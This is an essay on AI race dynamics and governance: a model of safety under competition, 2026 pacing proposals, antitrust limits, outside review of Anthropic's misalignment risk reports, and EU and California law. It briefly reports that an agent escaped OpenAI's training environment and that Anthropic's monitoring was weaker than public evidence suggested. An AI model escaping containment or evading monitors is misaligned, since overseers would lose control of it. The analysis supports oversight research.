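The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity, and still win. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, it chooses 0.5, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster. If enmity falls to 0.3, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

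With more teams, only the best team's lead over the second-best matters, and that lead tends to be smaller. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the average lead with n teams is 1/(n + 1), which is a third with two teams and a sixth with five. The average chance of disaster is then as follows.

| Enmity | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 19% | 39% |

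The percentages are calculated from invented capabilities and aren't forecasts. They do support the claim that a race with fewer teams is safer, other things being equal. But five teams that care little about losing to each other are slightly safer than two that care a lot, so merging developers is not the only way to reduce the danger.

Today's industry has few leading developers, which helps, but they are close together, which doesn't. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. How much they mind losing is less clear. Second place in a market still pays well, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both found. On the other hand, the campaigner Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place", and a developer that believes this has a strong reason to cut corners to stay first. (Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled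 that episode better.)

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is close behind has more reason to take risks. OpenAI's publication of its pretraining losses gives rivals that kind of information. But in their model, teams can't observe each other's precautions or make agreements about them. Real developers can do both, at least in principle, and most of the recent proposals depend on this.

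### The November proposals

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders published proposals for limiting the AI race. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators with employee-like access inside each developer, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to hold back dangerous models. For the speed limit, Amodei suggests barring a much more capable model from helping to develop later models for 60 to 90 days after its developer finishes it.

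In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Eli Lifland (2026) estimates that if every American developer applied the waiting period to each improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland welcomes the idea but thinks it is far too small. Lifland expects that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slower progress, more than America's lead over China allows, and therefore wants a pause and an international agreement. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. They disagree mainly about how hard alignment is, which neither can settle with the available evidence.

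Sam Altman and Greg Brockman would instead limit how capable AI may become relative to people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they propose that developers agree on a series of thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first threshold should be, who would check, or what would happen to a developer that ignored it.

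They suggest measuring capability by perplexity. This is a poor measure here because it misses the gains from reinforcement learning that set OpenAI's o3 apart from GPT-4o. A developer at the limit could keep making its model more capable without changing the model's perplexity. A waiting period doesn't need such a precise measure, although someone still has to decide which models count as much more capable.

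### Why competitors can't simply agree

If Anthropic alone delays a model, its customers can go to OpenAI. A joint slowdown by all the developers would work better because customers would have nowhere else to go, but it may be illegal for the same reason. American antitrust law lets a company slow down on its own but forbids rivals from agreeing to restrain competition unreasonably.

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit on 18 September. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports their argument that on 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay on pacing and the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed its proposals, the companies agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs say this makes their subscriptions worth less, but they don't object to any company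 slowing down by itself.

Public statements of support are weak evidence of an agreement, since none of the companies promised to delay anything specific. But the executives knew about the antitrust problem. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. A safety motive might not be a defense either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered the case of an engineers' association that banned its members from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court held that the association could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

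AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, and the Trump administration has dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable. If a shared standard required $50 million of safety testing for each new model, the testing would cost about a quarter of 1% of Anthropic's yearly research spending but half the budget of a newcomer with $100 million. Established developers could therefore want the standard for safety and still benefit from having less competition.

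The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) examines whether existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel. It probably can for some kinds of cooperation. Sharing reports of dangerous incidents or methods for testing models leaves each developer free to decide when to release a product, while agreeing on a release date or a ceiling on capability does not. A waiting period set by Congress would avoid the problem, because developers could obey it without making any agreement with their rivals. Concentration helps less than it seems to, because having fewer and larger developers makes an agreement easier to reach but also increases the harm it could do to customers if safety is only an excuse.

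### Commercial pressure and outside scrutiny

Critics of concentration argue that it leaves safety to a few companies, which have commercial reasons to neglect it and which hardly anyone outside can check.

Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) write in *Beyond Monoliths* that frontier developers have an incentive to understate risks so that they can release models sooner. The researchers want users to rely instead on many specialised models, with independent "judge" models rating them and "routers" sending each request to the best one. Several of them work for Martian, which develops model routers, so they also have a commercial interest in what they recommend.

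The incentive they describe is real, but it comes more from competition than from concentration. A developer rushes a release because it expects a rival to release first, and a monopolist would have less reason to rush. Replacing four developers with forty might make each less powerful but worsen the race. Their proposal is better suited to deployed models, since an insurer could use a judge model to check an assistant's decisions, but it would do little about a dangerous model that a developer uses only internally.

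The complaint about scrutiny is stronger, and METR's work with Anthropic is the best evidence on it. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. METR had ten business days to run its own tests. It did the work unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

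*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misaligned behaviour was low as of July. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also judged that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

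If the risk is low because models' capabilities are limited, the reassurance won't last long. At the pace of improvement METR has measured, the July finding was already well out of date by December.

The October review shows that outside reviewers can be critical, but their scrutiny was limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, though it removed nothing. An earlier review by METR (2026), published in May, reached a similar verdict on a different risk. It agreed that the danger of Claude automating research was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Among other errors, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

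Access has since improved. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on 15 October that it would give a METR team access like an employee's. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-level access, with no veto over publishing risk analysis") that the six METR staff have nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

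Evaluators have gained access to information that the public still can't see. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive private data and concluded that the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the assessment of research speed the same day, with redactions that Anthropic said were meant to keep useful information from other developers, but that also kept it from the public. The public has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but one small non-profit is now a bottleneck.

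### Six weeks, fourteen days and eighteen months

Amodei's November essay also described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for a law. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research.

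This was more than investors might have expected, since Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus a month earlier that Anthropic would pace itself only if the whole industry did. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a reader of the essay says that Anthropic is also shifting a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. If that is right, the shift is a bigger contribution than most donors could make, but it can't go in the table without numbers.

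Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland's model gives a median estimate that a six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Both claims can be true because Anthropic's researchers continue experiments and reinforcement learning during the delay, so most progress continues while the product arrives later. If the new model would add $2.5 billion a quarter to revenue, a six-week delay would cost the company over $1.1 billion in sales to push back dangerous capabilities by a few days.

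That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because postponing danger wasn't the delay's main purpose. If a thief copied the new model's weights, every safeguard Anthropic built around it would be useless. Six weeks that prevent such a theft would be worth far more than three days. Outsiders can't yet tell whether the delay made the weights much safer, and it would be good for the embedded evaluators to report on that. Protecting the weights also protects Anthropic's investment, so shareholders should like this safety measure.

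The 14-day wait serves Anthropic's interests less well, because its business plan is to use AI to build better AI. By waiting, Anthropic gives up less publicity but possibly more progress. Lifland estimates that keeping the wait throughout the period of rapid automation would delay the two milestones by about two and four weeks. Anthropic could also abandon the wait more easily, because customers would never notice.

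Anthropic has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. More accurate filters are good for both sales and safety, because a crude filter that blocks terrorists also blocks legitimate customers such as biology students. However, Anthropic can still use the unreleased models itself during the pause, so the pause reduces the risk from customers but not the risk from agents inside the company.

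Commercial and safety aims are hardest to separate in interpretability. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's team would shift from trying to fully understand neural networks to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. A full explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were improving. Anthropic already builds monitors on these tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

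A company that wanted quick commercial results might make the same choice, but so might a researcher who expected dangerous AI within two years and therefore saw little value in a ten-year project. Either way, the choice leaves a gap that governments and philanthropists could fill. Universities can do much of the slow, basic work on how models function with open-weight models, so it requires little access to the newest closed ones. But if Anthropic's researchers are right that a full explanation is very hard, progress will be slow even with the extra money.

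All of these measures are voluntary, and Anthropic has withdrawn such commitments before. Calvin points out that the latest version of its safety policy dropped a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from its training environment. It also says shared rules are needed so that cautious developers don't fall behind.

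### What the law requires of each layer

The European Union's AI Act sets duties according to who made the model and what people use it for. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to document it, give application companies the information they need to build on it, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules in August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

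An application company that fine-tunes a model doesn't usually become its developer in law. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, it takes on a developer's duties only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵, and ordinary fine-tuning might use a thousandth of that. A company like Cursor, which puts a lot of further training into open-weight models, has more reason to check whether it exceeds the threshold.

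The one-third threshold is easy to apply, but computing is the wrong measure for safety. Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals of dangerous requests with far less than a third of the computing used to train the original. A company that did this would change the model's behaviour more than one that used a hundred times as much computing to teach it insurance law.

Application companies have separate duties that depend on how their software is used. Software that sets prices for life or health insurance counts as high-risk and needs risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. An assistant that only helps settle car insurance claims probably doesn't count as high-risk. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved that year to postpone them to December 2027 or later. For now, European law puts a heavier burden on model developers than on the companies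 that build on their models.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies almost entirely to developers. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to those that also have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, describe each new model's risks, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger.

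| What the company does | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a frontier model | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security, documentation | Published safety plan, risk disclosures, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| Modifies another company's model | A developer's duties if it uses over a third of the original computing | None, unless its own training passes 10²⁶ operations |
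| Builds an application | Depends on the use; heaviest for high-risk uses, once those rules apply | None |
| Uses an application at work | Human oversight of high-risk uses, once those rules apply | None |

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The law probably works mainly through publicity and by giving employees and courts a written promise to compare with what the company did. Congress could override it. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated would have displaced significant parts of state law, according to Mowshowitz. But Amodei argues in his November essay that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

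SB 53 also requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. METR therefore still needs Anthropic's consent to work inside the company, and it depends on donors to fund the staff who work there.
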